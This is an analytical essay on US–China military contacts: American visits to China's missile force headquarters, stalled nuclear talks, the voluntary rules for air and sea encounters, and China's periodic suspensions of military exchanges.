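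Jing was senior enough to correct Zhu. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Meeting the Man behind the Missiles*, he told his guests that his seat on the Central Military Commission put him "in a position to clarify the issue". But he was repeating a pledge China had made in 1964. Rumsfeld learned that the policy still stood, which was useful after Zhu's outburst, but he could not tell from this whether China would keep to it in a war over Taiwan.

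The PLA refused Rumsfeld's request to see its national command centre in the Western Hills, as it had refused Cohen in 1998. It evidently considered the centre, which was for directing a war, more sensitive than the missile force headquarters, where officers could give a briefing.

### An invitation without a date

When President Bush met President Hu Jintao in April 2006, he invited Jing to STRATCOM, and Hu accepted. Assistant Secretary of Defense Peter Rodman brought up the invitation again in Beijing that June. In October General James Cartwright, who ran STRATCOM, said he also wanted to discuss how the two countries could avoid collisions between satellites. Three months later the PLA destroyed one of its own satellites in an anti-satellite test.

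Jing still hadn't set a date. In January 2007 People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, blamed his schedule, saying the Spring Festival was coming and after that he would be preparing for the autumn's party congress. But the Jamestown Foundation pointed out that Jing had found time to visit Chile and Argentina in December 2006. Pentagon officials reportedly thought the PLA feared that talks about its nuclear forces would help the Americans target them.

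That fear was a weak reason to refuse a trip to Nebraska, where Jing could have listened and said little. The PLA may have worried more about what the Americans would expect in return.

### Skelton's questions

The most detailed account of a visit to the headquarters is a leaked U.S. Embassy Beijing cable, *China Nuclear Force Commander Reiterates "No First Use" Policy to CODEL Skelton* (2007). Representative Ike Skelton, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, brought a congressional delegation to see Jing on 27 August 2007.

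Jing answered the hardest questions in general terms. Madeleine Bordallo, the delegate from Guam, asked why China was making nuclear weapons in large numbers. He replied that the danger lay with the people who controlled weapons, not with the weapons, and that China kept only the minimum it needed for self-defence. Representative Jeff Flake asked how hundreds of missiles pointed at Taiwan fitted a defensive posture. Jing said they targeted "independence forces" rather than the Taiwanese people.

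Jing was more specific about safety. He said the missile force acted only on orders from the Central Military Commission, and that the commanding general, the political commissar and the chief of staff all had to sign them. He himself had to apply for access to launch facilities, and his staff escorted him there. His operations director also named five types of nuclear missile and two conventional ones.

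The Pentagon already knew about the missiles. The launch procedure was probably the most useful thing the delegation heard, because it bore on the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Describing it also wouldn't have helped anyone find a launcher. But the visitors couldn't verify Jing's account. When Skelton asked Jing what he most worried might go wrong, he said that he had full confidence in his subordinates.

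Skelton also urged the Second Artillery to open a dialogue with STRATCOM. Jing agreed that a visit would help "strategic trust", but the cable records no date for one.

The first senior Chinese officer to visit STRATCOM was General Xu Caihou, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. He stopped there briefly in October 2009, during a tour that also included the Naval Academy, an air base in Nevada and an aircraft carrier. STRATCOM called the visit part of "an historic effort" to develop the military relationship. Xu outranked Jing, so the PLA could fairly say it had returned Rumsfeld's visit. But Xu didn't run the missile force, and the Pentagon kept asking for Jing.

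### Gates and the stealth fighter

Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, visited Beijing in January 2011 and proposed a strategic dialogue on nuclear weapons, missile defence, space and cyber warfare. On 10 January the defence minister, Liang Guanglie, said China would "consider and study" the proposal. Gates said he was pleased, but The Washington Times (2011) reported that Liang had rebuffed him, which was closer to the truth, at least about nuclear weapons.

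The next day China flew its first stealth fighter, the J-20. Gates asked Hu about the flight, and Hu seemed surprised and asked Liang whether it had happened. *Pomp and Substance* (Glaser 2011) reports that Hu said later in the meeting that the test was planned in advance and was unrelated to the visit. American analysts disagreed about whether the flight was a deliberate show of force or a failure of coordination between the army and the civilian leaders. Gates said at the time that he believed Hu. In his memoir he called the test a "politically portentous stunt" (quoted in Kulacki 2014, *Robert Gates on China*).

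China made little effort to hide the aircraft, whatever Hu knew. Photographs of it taxiing had appeared online before Gates landed, and people climbed trees near the airfield to watch it fly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011). China was more willing to show a weapon than to discuss policy, as it was with the aircraft carrier and the missing cyber briefing three years later.

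Gates went to Qinghe on 12 January. Afterwards, a reporter at the Great Wall asked him whether he had received assurances or learned anything about China's nuclear strategy. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Media Availability with Secretary Gates at the Great Wall of China* (2011), he replied by listing topics: nuclear strategy, the no-first-use policy, command and control, and "several other subjects". He called the conversation "pretty open" but gave no examples of what he had learned.

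He also didn't mention seeing a missile, a bunker or an operations room. AFP's *US defence chief hails 'successful' China visit* (2011) said he had toured China's "nuclear command centre", which sounds more revealing than his own description. AFP added that China had turned down American requests to see some other sensitive command posts.

### Did Jing ever go?

Gates told reporters that Jing had accepted an invitation to STRATCOM. In *Gates says China relations ready for next level*, an article for the Pentagon's news service, Garamone (2011) wrote that the trip would take place later that year.

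The PLA never confirmed this in public. It had issued its statement summing up Gates's visit before he met Jing, so it could not have included the acceptance. A week later in Washington, Hu and President Obama issued a joint statement that mentioned neither the trip nor a strategic dialogue. On 27 April a PLA spokesman would not acknowledge that China was even considering them. That month Glaser noticed a wider Chinese reluctance to settle the rest of the year's exchanges, possibly because officials expected new arms sales to Taiwan.

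In May 2011 the Second Artillery's political commissar, Zhang Haiyang, who led the force jointly with Jing, traveled to the United States with the chief of the general staff. The delegation toured destroyers in Virginia, an army post, an air base and the National Training Center, but Kan lists no stop at STRATCOM. The PLA was evidently willing to send a leader of its missile force to American bases, but either it did not want him at STRATCOM, which mattered most to the Americans, or it did not want the visit to look like the start of a nuclear dialogue.

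Jing gave up his command in 2012. Kan's chronology runs to December 2014 and is detailed enough to include a visit by a PLA band, but it lists no trip by Jing to Nebraska. Gates probably accurately reported what he heard. Hu had accepted the same invitation in 2006, and accepting it committed China to very little as long as nobody had to choose a date.

Gates appears to have been the last defence secretary to visit the headquarters. The next two to visit China were Leon Panetta, who toured a frigate and a submarine in 2012, and Chuck Hagel, who toured the aircraft carrier in 2014. James Mattis went to Beijing in 2018 and met Wei Fenghe, who had commanded the missile force before he became defence minister.

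### What can visitors learn at a headquarters?

Visiting the headquarters let Rumsfeld and Gates question the missile force's commander, who had spent decades in the force and had run a base that held missiles for use against Taiwan. They could also hear how he explained Chinese policy and where he became vague. Such a meeting might help in a later crisis, though the unanswered calls after the EP-3 collision suggest that Americans shouldn't have counted on it.

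The no-first-use pledge was less informative, because China had already published it. The obvious follow-up question was whether it had exceptions. The Pentagon reported in 2011 that some PLA officers had written about the need to spell out exceptions, for example if a conventional attack threatened to destroy China's nuclear force, but it saw no sign that China's leaders would adopt them. No public account of the three visits mentions Jing discussing such a case. Gates and Jing talked about the policy, so Gates may have raised it, but he didn't say so.

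Visitors can learn the number of missiles only if their hosts tell them, and they must then decide whether to believe it. Readiness is harder to judge from an office, because it depends on where crews keep the warheads, how quickly they can fit them and how often they practise. Neither military would show the other its war plans. Xu presumably did not see American plans at STRATCOM, where section 1201 restricted what his hosts could tell him about nuclear operations.

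The PLA did open a few other parts of the missile force to Americans. In June 2008 a group of senior American sergeants visited the force's school for non-commissioned officers in Wuhan. In July 2011 Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met Jing and saw a short-range missile, which was more than Gates is known to have seen. The Second Artillery had described that type of missile to Skelton as conventional, so Mullen learned little about China's nuclear forces from the visit.

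The Americans visited the missile force headquarters at Qinghe three times, while Xu visited STRATCOM, the American nuclear headquarters, once. The Americans were still dissatisfied, because they also briefed the PLA on American policy and got less information in return. In December 2010 the Pentagon gave Chinese officers the same briefings on its nuclear, missile defence and space reviews that it gave to allies, and the PLA briefed on its own strategy and modernisation. At the next round, a year later, the PLA briefed only on a defence white paper that China had already published.

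### The talks the visits were meant to open

The Clinton administration had made nuclear forces a priority for military talks by 1998. That June, the US and Chinese presidents agreed not to target strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. Kan calls the agreement symbolic because there was no way to implement it. Obama and Hu repeated it in 2009.

Bush and Hu agreed in 2006 to hold discussions on nuclear strategy, but by June 2007 the PLA had not set a date. It made a small concession that December by including a deputy chief of staff of the Second Artillery in its delegation to the annual defence talks. Experts from both sides met in Washington on 21 and 22 April 2008 for the first official talks on nuclear strategy and policy. The Pentagon told Congress in August 2010 that the PLA had not agreed to another round.

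Unofficial talks continued, sponsored by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. These were "Track 1.5" meetings, in which officials usually take part in a private capacity alongside scholars. Participants could discuss ideas without committing their governments, but this also meant that no Chinese participant could promise anything.

Gates got part of what he wanted in May 2011, when the two governments held their first Strategic Security Dialogue in Washington. It brought together officials from the PLA and China's Foreign Ministry with American officers and diplomats. They discussed cyber and maritime disputes, but only cyber was among the four subjects Gates had proposed. The second round, in 2012, covered the same topics. The other three subjects, nuclear policy, missile defence and space, came up at separate defence talks that December, but only as part of a long list that included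 North Korea and Afghanistan.

The Americans kept trying other approaches. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, spoke about deterrence at an annual conference in Beijing in November 2013. Air Force Global Strike Command said he was the first American operational commander to take part in it.

The Track 1.5 talks lapsed in 2019. In November 2023 American and Chinese diplomats held an official round on arms control in Washington, but China suspended the talks the following July over arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department and China's Foreign Ministry led the November round, so the Pentagon did not get the direct exchange with the missile force that it had sought.

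The military talks of November 2026 dealt with crises and safety at sea. In its 2025 white paper, China still offered the no-first-use pledge rather than figures on its nuclear weapons, as Jing had done with Rumsfeld 20 years earlier.

### Who was holding back?

In his memoir, Gates blamed the generals, writing that the PLA "hadn't received the memo" about the 2006 agreement and that its leaders were "leery of a real dialogue". He suspected that they didn't want Chinese civilians in the room, according to The Diplomat's *Robert Gates Worries About China's Growing Military* (2014). The same article pointed out that this explanation is convenient for American officials, because a general acting on his own damages the relationship less than one following orders from the top.

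The PLA apparently regarded the Second Artillery as an operational force with no role in discussing nuclear policy. This fits what Jing told Skelton about carrying out the commission's orders, but not his claim to Rumsfeld that he could clarify policy because he sat on the commission. Kan adds that the PLA saw uncertainty as part of its deterrent.

Inexperience may also have made the officers cautious. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), scientists from China's nuclear weapons establishment readily talked with American laboratory scientists and hosted them. They were confident that their experts could hold their own, partly because foreigners had helped them gain experience of such meetings. If that is right, officers of the missile force might have become more willing to talk once they had attended some meetings.

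Kulacki put more weight on a substantive disagreement. China wants the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but American officials consider China's own promise meaningless. He also thought Gates was poorly informed about Chinese policy. Gates had written that he had not heard the leaders of any other nuclear country, including China, say they wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, although China has called for their elimination since 1964. American officials who dismissed such statements could hardly expect the PLA to see much point in explaining them again.

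Later events count against Gates's explanation that disobedient generals were the main obstacle to the talks. If he was right, the talks should have gone better once a Chinese leader had firm control of the army. Gates said in 2014 that Xi had much firmer control than Hu, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping has firmer grip on PLA than Hu Jintao did*. Yet China suspended the official arms control talks of 2023 before a second round, and the Foreign Ministry, not the PLA, announced the suspension. The reluctance under Xi therefore looks like government policy, though the generals may well have resisted under Hu.

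## Why has China signed rules for encounters but resisted disclosure?

While talks on nuclear weapons stalled, the American and Chinese militaries signed several agreements on avoiding accidents and reaching each other in a crisis. These agreements require little of China, because nearly all of them are voluntary and each side decides what to tell the other. One of them covers disclosure, and China signed it on the same terms. China has mostly avoided commitments that would oblige it to answer questions or let the Americans check the answers, rather than all forms of openness.

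### A forum and a telephone

The first agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, set up meetings on safety. Its stated purpose, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014), was to "promote common understandings" about what each side's ships and aircraft do. Officers could choose what to disclose at the meetings, and the agreement gave captains and pilots no instructions for encounters with the other side.

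The EP-3 collision came three years later, on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter hit the American plane more than 75 miles from Hainan and the Chinese pilot died. According to Kan, the PLA had begun intercepting American reconnaissance flights aggressively in December 2000. China accused the American crew of turning into the fighter. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, find this hard to believe, because the EP-3 was much larger and slower. Both taught law at the US Naval War College, so they are not neutral, but their point about the aircraft is reasonable.

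The safety talks did little about such incidents for another decade. Glaser (2015), in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, called the 1998 agreement "essentially moribund" until Xi took power in late 2012. Officers still met under it occasionally, including in October 2010.

The PLA agreed to the defence hotline in November 2007, when Gates visited Beijing. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship, south of Hainan, but Gates did not use the hotline. By the Pentagon's account, one of the five vessels belonged to the Chinese navy, two were civilian government ships and two were trawlers.

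In 2015 the two militaries added an annex on using their telephone link in a crisis. According to the text published by the USC US-China Institute, the side requesting a call sends a written proposal stating who is calling, whom they want to speak to, the reason for the call and two possible times. It should normally give 48 hours' notice, and the other side should reply in writing within 24 hours. In a crisis the caller can skip the notice, and the other side can offer a different officer if the right one is unavailable.

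The annex is voluntary, and the written reply can be a refusal. The Chinese officers who ignored the American ambassador's calls in 2001 could have followed its procedure by turning him down within a day. That would have been some improvement, since he would at least have known that somebody had received his message, but a day is a long time to wait when a damaged aircraft and its crew are on a Chinese runway.

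### The agreements of 2014 and 2015

Pacific navies had been discussing a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea since 2000. *Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (Le Mière, 2014) reports that China was the only country to reject it in 2012. In December 2013 a Chinese navy ship nearly collided with the American cruiser *Cowpens* in the South China Sea. American officials said the ships came within about 100 yards of each other. In April 2014 the 21 members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium approved the Code at a meeting China hosted in Qingdao. Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014) presented it as a way to prevent incidents like the near-collision.

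Chinese vice admiral Xu Hongmeng emphasised at Qingdao that the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) was voluntary, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*. The Code "is not legally binding", and the Western Pacific Naval Symposium will not arbitrate disputes that arise from it, according to *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), a private bilingual copy of the text.

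The next agreements followed an incident on 19 August 2014, when a Chinese J-11 fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol plane east of Hainan. According to the Pentagon's spokesman, quoted in Dutton's *MOUs* (2015), the fighter crossed directly beneath the P-8 three times, once with 50 to 100 feet between them. It also passed in front of the P-8's nose with its belly turned to show its weapons, so the fighter's pilot couldn't see the P-8. Then it brought its wingtip within 20 feet of the P-8 and rolled over the top of it, about 45 feet away.

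Eight weeks of negotiations followed, in which working groups held five week-long meetings, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*. Xi had suggested to President Obama in June 2013 that the two militaries explore confidence-building measures, so the Chinese officers had some political backing. In November 2014 the two defence ministries signed the memoranda on notifying each other of major activities and on rules of behaviour.

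The second memorandum still had no rules for encounters between aircraft. The ministries added these in an annex, which they signed in Beijing and Washington on 15 and 18 September 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2015). In 2018, China, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed voluntary guidelines for military aircraft, according to BloombergQuint's *U.S., China Agree to Asia Defense Rules to Avoid Air Crashes*.

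| Agreement | What each side should do | What it reveals | Does it bind? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (1998) | Meet to discuss safety | Whatever officers choose to say | It sets up talks but no rules of conduct | Both sides' ships and aircraft |
| Defence hotline (2008) and crisis annex (2015) | Answer a request for a call, with a yes or a no | The reason for the call | The annex is voluntary | Military crises |
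| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (2014) | Keep a safe distance, signal clearly, avoid threatening acts | Identity, plus position and intended movement if the captain agrees | No | Unplanned meetings of navies at sea |
| Notice memorandum (2014) | Brief the other side on policy, invite observers to exercises | Policy, and whatever the host shows of an exercise | No | Policy documents, and exercises that a side hosts or co-hosts |
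| Rules-of-behaviour memorandum (2014) | Follow agreed safety rules, including the Code | Much the same as the Code | No | Naval ships and military aircraft |
| Air annex (2015) | Intercept safely, use the radio, avoid listed acts | Identity and intended movement, if the pilot agrees | No | Military aircraft that meet in flight |

### One interception under the rules

Suppose a Chinese fighter intercepts an American P-8 patrol aircraft 60 nautical miles off Hainan. The P-8 is outside China's territorial airspace, which ends 12 nautical miles from the coast. It is above China's exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles and in which China controls fishing and drilling. The two governments disagree about what foreign militaries may do there.

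Neither side has to announce its flight. Under the air annex, the Americans should not interfere with live firing in a danger area that China has declared. But The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) points out that the same sentence of the annex preserves their freedom of overflight. The P-8's crew could cite that clause and keep flying.

The fighter's pilot should not approach at a speed he cannot control. He should call in English on an international distress frequency, identify himself and say how he plans to manoeuvre. The Code lists 121.5 and 243 MHz for first calls between naval ships and aircraft. A caller who doesn't know the other craft's call sign should address it as "unknown station" and add details such as its position, course and speed, so that the right crew knows the call is for them.

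The Americans should reply in the same way, but neither crew is obliged to say anything. The annex calls for only enough disclosure to avoid a collision. It does not require the P-8's crew to explain what they are listening for, or the fighter's pilot to reveal his orders.

The rules set no minimum distance. The intercepting pilot should keep a safe separation, and the crew of the intercepted plane should avoid reckless manoeuvres. What counts as safe depends on the circumstances. For ships, the Code lists visibility, traffic, each vessel's manoeuvrability, the state of the sea, engine reliability, the crew's training and how well each captain understands the other's intentions. By 2024 the same rule also covered aircraft, according to *CUESの関連規定* (2024) from Japan's Ministry of Defense. A captain can estimate most of these factors but can only guess at a foreign crew's training.

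The pilots should also avoid aerobatics, dangerous use of lasers, moves that stop the other aircraft from manoeuvring safely, and rude language or gestures. The roll over the P-8 in August 2014 would clearly have broken these rules. Commanders can raise any complaint about a safe pass at the next safety talks, and either government can request a hotline call after a collision.

The Code works in a similar way for ships. Captains should call each other on VHF channel 16 and avoid pointing guns, missiles or fire-control radar at the other ship. The *Cowpens* case suggests that the Code leaves much room for argument, because each navy could have quoted it against the other. A lone ship should keep out of the way of a formation, and the *Cowpens* had been watching a Chinese carrier group. But ships in a formation should also do what they can to avoid a collision, and every captain should keep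 a safe distance.

The *Impeccable* case shows a larger gap. The Code applies to naval ships and aircraft, so it would have covered at most one of the five Chinese vessels. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* notes that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft, and finds the Code's geographical scope unclear. Obama and Xi committed to rules for coast guards in 2015, but there were still none in 2021.

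The word "unplanned" is also a problem. The Code defines an unplanned encounter as one in which ships or aircraft meet "casually or unexpectedly", but a fighter sent to meet a patrol plane isn't meeting it casually. The air annex is better on this point because it explicitly covers interceptions.

### Have the rules changed how pilots behave?

Kraska and Pedrozo think the air annex made things worse. International law already requires military pilots to fly with "due regard" for the safety of other aircraft. The annex says that the two sides "should" follow the relevant convention, where a legal text would use "shall". It encourages radio contact but states that it is optional. It also lets each side keep a safe separation under its national rules, although Kraska and Pedrozo consider China's rules unlawful. They suspect that the phrase about reckless manoeuvres by the intercepted plane will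 make it easier for China to blame American crews, as China did in 2001.

Their drafting criticisms are mostly sound, but the binding law they prefer did not prevent the collision in 2001 or the near miss in 2014. It is much easier to say that a pilot did a barrel roll than that he showed too little "due regard", so a list of specific acts gives officers something definite to complain about, even if no court would enforce it.

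American officers also wanted some of the loose wording. Several of the annex's provisions apply only if the mission permits. Glaser gives the example of a US bomber flying through China's air defence identification zone over the East China Sea, where China asks foreign aircraft to identify themselves. The flight is meant to show that the United States doesn't need China's permission, so the crew probably wouldn't answer a Chinese fighter. The United States, like China, therefore signed because it could decline to comply.

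The early results were better at sea than in the air. The American ship *Fort Worth* used the Code when it met a Chinese warship in the South China Sea, and Admiral Michelle Howard called the Code a success in 2015, according to a report on Pacific Command's website. Both navies also practised the signals several times. The two air forces did not hold joint exercises and had no plans to practise theirs.

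Glaser counted at least five unsafe aerial intercepts in 2014 and fewer over the following year, before the air annex existed. On 15 September 2015, the first of the two signing dates, a Chinese fighter came within 500 feet of an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane. The crew called the approach unsafe, but a Pentagon spokesman saw no sign of a near collision, according to The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015).

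The intercepts soon got closer again. According to the American account in the Lowy Institute's *US claims unsafe intercept Chinese jets*, Chinese jets flew within 50 feet of an American plane in May 2016 and forced it to descend. The next month a Chinese J-10 approached an American RC-135 at high speed and reportedly came within 100 feet. *Flying the Unfriendly Skies* (Cheng 2016) notes that two US cabinet members were in Beijing at the time.

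The Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was close to 300. American officials reported fewer risky intercepts after President Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a comparable total for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the decline lasted.

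The Pentagon decides which intercepts count as risky, and its totals don't account for the number of flights. If the Americans flew twice as often, risky intercepts would double even if Chinese pilots behaved as before. But there were more risky intercepts in two years than in the previous decade, and extra flights alone probably can't explain such a large increase.

The timing is more informative than the totals, because the same rules applied during the surge of 2021–23 and the fall that followed. The political relationship changed, and perhaps so did the orders that pilots received. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence analyst quoted by MarineLink in 2015, said the Code was designed only to avert accidents caused by reckless or overly assertive captains. Such rules may work well enough against a pilot who is showing off, but they can do little about one who flies close because his commander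 wants him to.

### What China has to notify

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014) is worded as a disclosure agreement and mentions transparency, reciprocity and "steadily increasing openness". China's defence ministry signed it, which counts against the view that the PLA objects to transparency in principle.

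The practical terms are much weaker than the language. Under the first annex, the two sides intend to brief each other on white papers, strategy documents and major speeches, and either may ask to meet the authors. This is transparency of intentions, the kind Chinese officials prefer, and most of the documents are public or soon will be. China has not published a general defence white paper since 2019, so it has had fewer documents to brief on.

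The second annex covers inviting observers to exercises. The host doesn't have to invite anyone, but if it does, it chooses the programme and should send a written invitation at least eight weeks ahead. Despite the memorandum's title, neither annex requires notice of large exercises or troop movements. The PLA could hold a major exercise around Taiwan without telling the Americans beforehand and still comply with the memorandum.

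Outsiders cannot easily establish what either side has notified. The memorandum provides for a yearly meeting of colonels or civilians of similar rank. Each side should give the other a list of the past year's notifications at least two weeks before the meeting, and afterwards they write a joint assessment for senior officials. But neither side may disclose the content of a notification to third parties without written permission, and both must agree to any public statement. Neither government appears to have published a list.

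This secrecy has a sensible purpose, since officers may speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing how much the mechanism is used. The two governments could publish the number of notifications each year without revealing their content, which would be enough to show whether "steadily increasing" was true.

Missile launches are a better test, because outsiders can see whether a launch took place. The memorandum has no annex on launches, although the two sides can add one at any time, and China and the United States have no known launch-notice agreement outside it. China and Russia, however, agreed in October 2009 to warn each other about ballistic missile and space rocket launches, and they extended the agreement in 2020.

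So China does not regard launch notices as too dangerous to give. A notice usually gives a time window, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down, and satellites would detect the launch within minutes anyway. The Russian agreement fits Chen Zhou's view that disclosure follows trust. It also has a practical explanation, because Russia shares a long border with China and has missile-warning radars, so a surprise launch could quickly cause alarm there.

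The United States also watches for launches, and a mistake in Washington would be just as dangerous. In September 2024, China gave the United States some advance notice of the intercontinental missile test into the Pacific. The Pentagon welcomed this as a step in the right direction, but ships and aircraft needed a warning anyway because the missile was going to land in the open ocean. Korda describes the launches in western China that December without mentioning any such notice.

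One notice before a very visible test is weak evidence that China has changed its policy. China decided when to give it, whom to tell and how much to say. An agreement would take away those choices, and losing them is probably a bigger obstacle than anything a notice would reveal.

### Safer patrols or fewer patrols?

Chinese officials mostly want encounters to stop, while American officials want them to be safer. General Fan Changlong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, said the United States should halt its "close-in" surveillance of China by air and sea. According to The Diplomat, China held up the air annex by insisting on this. China eventually signed without getting a halt to the surveillance.

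Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 encounters a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a collision. The two militaries should then expect one collision every ten years. They could make that one every 20 years by halving the risk in each encounter, as the Americans propose, or by halving the number of patrols, as the Chinese propose. Both methods avoid the same number of collisions but put the burden on different countries, so the two sides can't settle their disagreement by arithmetic.

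In the Chinese view, American patrols cause the danger, because Chinese fighters would not be flying beside American planes off Hainan if those planes were not there. Mark Valencia, who was an adjunct scholar at a research institute in Hainan, made much of this case in The Diplomat. He argued that Washington confuses merchant ships' freedom of navigation with a right to spy. He also doubted that safety rules would do much, since most encounters are planned.

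American officials reply that international law allows the patrols. John Kerry, then secretary of state, said in September 2015 that the United States would not accept restrictions on navigation and overflight. China sent an intelligence ship to watch the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2014, which helps the American case.

Many Americans also suspect that China makes its interceptions dangerous on purpose. Kraska and Pedrozo think China wants to drive American surveillance out of the region. If so, safe interceptions wouldn't help, because they would give the Americans no reason to fly less. The intercept counts fit this suspicion fairly well, though they don't prove it. A fall in the counts after a summit suggests that Chinese leaders can reduce the risk when they want to, but it could also mean that they hadn't realised how aggressive some units had become.

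Patrols by American aircraft and ships collect some of the information about the PLA that China won't disclose, such as how its radars work and where its submarines go. Rules that make these patrols safer also protect this intelligence gathering. A government that values secrecy has reason to be wary of such rules, and China was reluctant to accept them. It rejected the Code in 2012 and delayed the air annex. Saying that China prefers rules to disclosure therefore overstates its support for the rules.

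### Why China signed anyway

China had several reasons to accept the rules once they were voluntary. Glaser gives much of the credit to Xi, who she thinks recognised that accidents were becoming more likely and could damage the whole relationship. The Chinese navy was also sailing farther from home, so it had more to gain from rules that protect ships off other countries' coasts. The Hudson Institute's *Hagel's Visit Highlights Greater Chinese Military Transparency* links this wider presence, and the more frequent meetings with foreign forces that it brings, to China's growing willingness to explain itself.

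Status was another reason for China to sign. Zhou (2015), in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, wrote that the rules of behaviour put the two militaries on a more equal footing, although China's was much weaker. Kraska and Pedrozo make the same point more critically, calling the air annex "a trophy of great power status". Zhou also described the 2014 agreement as the first confidence-building measure between the two militaries, overlooking the earlier hotline and 1998 talks.

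His point about equality explains why China signed the encounter rules but resisted disclosure better than his history does. A rule about safe distance, unlike a list of missile sites, applies in the same way to a strong air force and a weak one. A Chinese officer could therefore agree with everything Teng and Lu wrote about transparency and still sign the encounter rules.

That explanation doesn't account for China's resistance to sharing launch notices, which it gives to Russia and which would not help the United States find a missile. It also doesn't explain why the rules for encounters are so loose. The memorandum on accidents that the two militaries were drafting in late 2026 could test this. It could set a minimum distance for interceptions, say 500 feet. This limit would reveal nothing about either air force, but pilots would know when they had broken it, and radar records could settle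 many later disputes. If China refused the limit, fear of disclosure would not convincingly explain why.

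## When has China cut off military contacts, and what survived?

China has cut off some of its military contacts with the United States six times since 1999, and in 2024 it also halted arms control talks. Its usual reason was American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington made similar cuts in 1989 and 2001. Most of the Chinese suspensions were partial and lasted less than a year. China readily stopped senior visits, joint drills and nuclear talks, while regular lower-level talks tended to continue or resume within months.

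| Start | Who cut contact, and why | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Washington, over the killing of protesters | Military contacts and arms sales | Diplomatic relations | Over four years for contacts |
| May 1999 | Beijing, over the bombing of its Belgrade embassy | Senior visits, yearly defence talks | Diplomatic relations | About eight months |
| April 2001 | Washington, after the EP-3 collision | American ship and aircraft visits, social contacts | Meetings that the defence secretary approved one by one | About a year and a half |
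| Autumn 2007 | Beijing, over arms sales to Taiwan | Maritime safety talks, some Hong Kong port calls | A visit by Gates, yearly defence talks | About four months |
| October 2008 | Beijing, over arms sales to Taiwan | Several meetings, nonproliferation talks | Other exchanges, coordination against pirates off Somalia | Nearly five months |
| January 2010 | Beijing, over arms sales to Taiwan | Senior visits, student delegations | A Hong Kong port call, some meetings in Beijing | Seven to eight months |
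| September 2011 | Beijing, over arms sales to Taiwan | A visit by the head of Pacific Command, an army band's tour, two joint drills | Yearly defence talks | Under three months |
| August 2022 | Beijing, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Three military channels | Meetings between the presidents | 15 months until China agreed to restore them |
| July 2024 | Beijing, over arms sales to Taiwan | Arms control talks | Military talks, including a call between commanders | No resumption by May 2026 |

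The entries up to 2011 are based mainly on Kan's chronology. The end dates are partly a matter of judgement, because contacts usually resumed one at a time. After the 2001 collision, for example, the yearly defence talks resumed in late 2002, but the PLA did not regard the relationship as fully restored until Rumsfeld visited Beijing in October 2005.

### A favour or a precaution?

Beijing grants military contact when relations are good and withholds it when they are bad. The 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses found that the PLA's leaders saw the relationship as "a vehicle to pursue strategic political ends", not as a set of professional military activities. On that view, cancelling a visit is a sensible way to protest because it is visible, does China little harm, and is something China can reverse whenever it likes.

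American officials say they want contact most when relations are bad, because that is when a mistake is most likely to turn into a fight. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in January 2011 that military contact should be reliable and not used as a "reward or favor" or a punishment. Clifford Kupchan, chair of the consultancy Eurasia Group, made a similar case at a Beijing forum in July 2026, recalling that Washington and Moscow had kept arms control separate from the rest of their rivalry (The Korea Times, *Why US and China are struggling to reach a consensus*, 2026).

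Washington hasn't always followed this principle. Four weeks after the 2001 collision, a Defense Department memo outlined a full suspension of contacts with the PLA. The White House objected, so Rumsfeld approved or refused each contact individually, explaining that "it really wasn't business as usual". The PLA then spent years seeking a visit from him. Each government seems to have withheld contact when it thought the other wanted it more.

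China answers Schiffer's argument by saying that military talks cannot be normal while the United States arms Taiwan. People's Daily's *China urges utmost prudence in U.S. approach to Taiwan question* (2026) reports that Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, linked the health of military ties to American conduct on Taiwan. He cited the August 1982 communiqué, in which Washington said it intended "gradually to reduce" its arms sales to the island. American officials reply that US law requires them to help Taiwan defend itself. Gates added in 2010 that the sales were partly a response to China's own military build-up, much of it aimed at Taiwan.

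China has a fair complaint about the communiqué, since US arms sales to Taiwan have grown rather than shrunk. But that justifies cancelling a military band's tour more than it justifies cancelling a meeting on avoiding collisions, which protects Chinese pilots as well as American ones. China may be deliberately accepting the risk of collisions, because safer encounters make it easier for the United States to continue its patrols.

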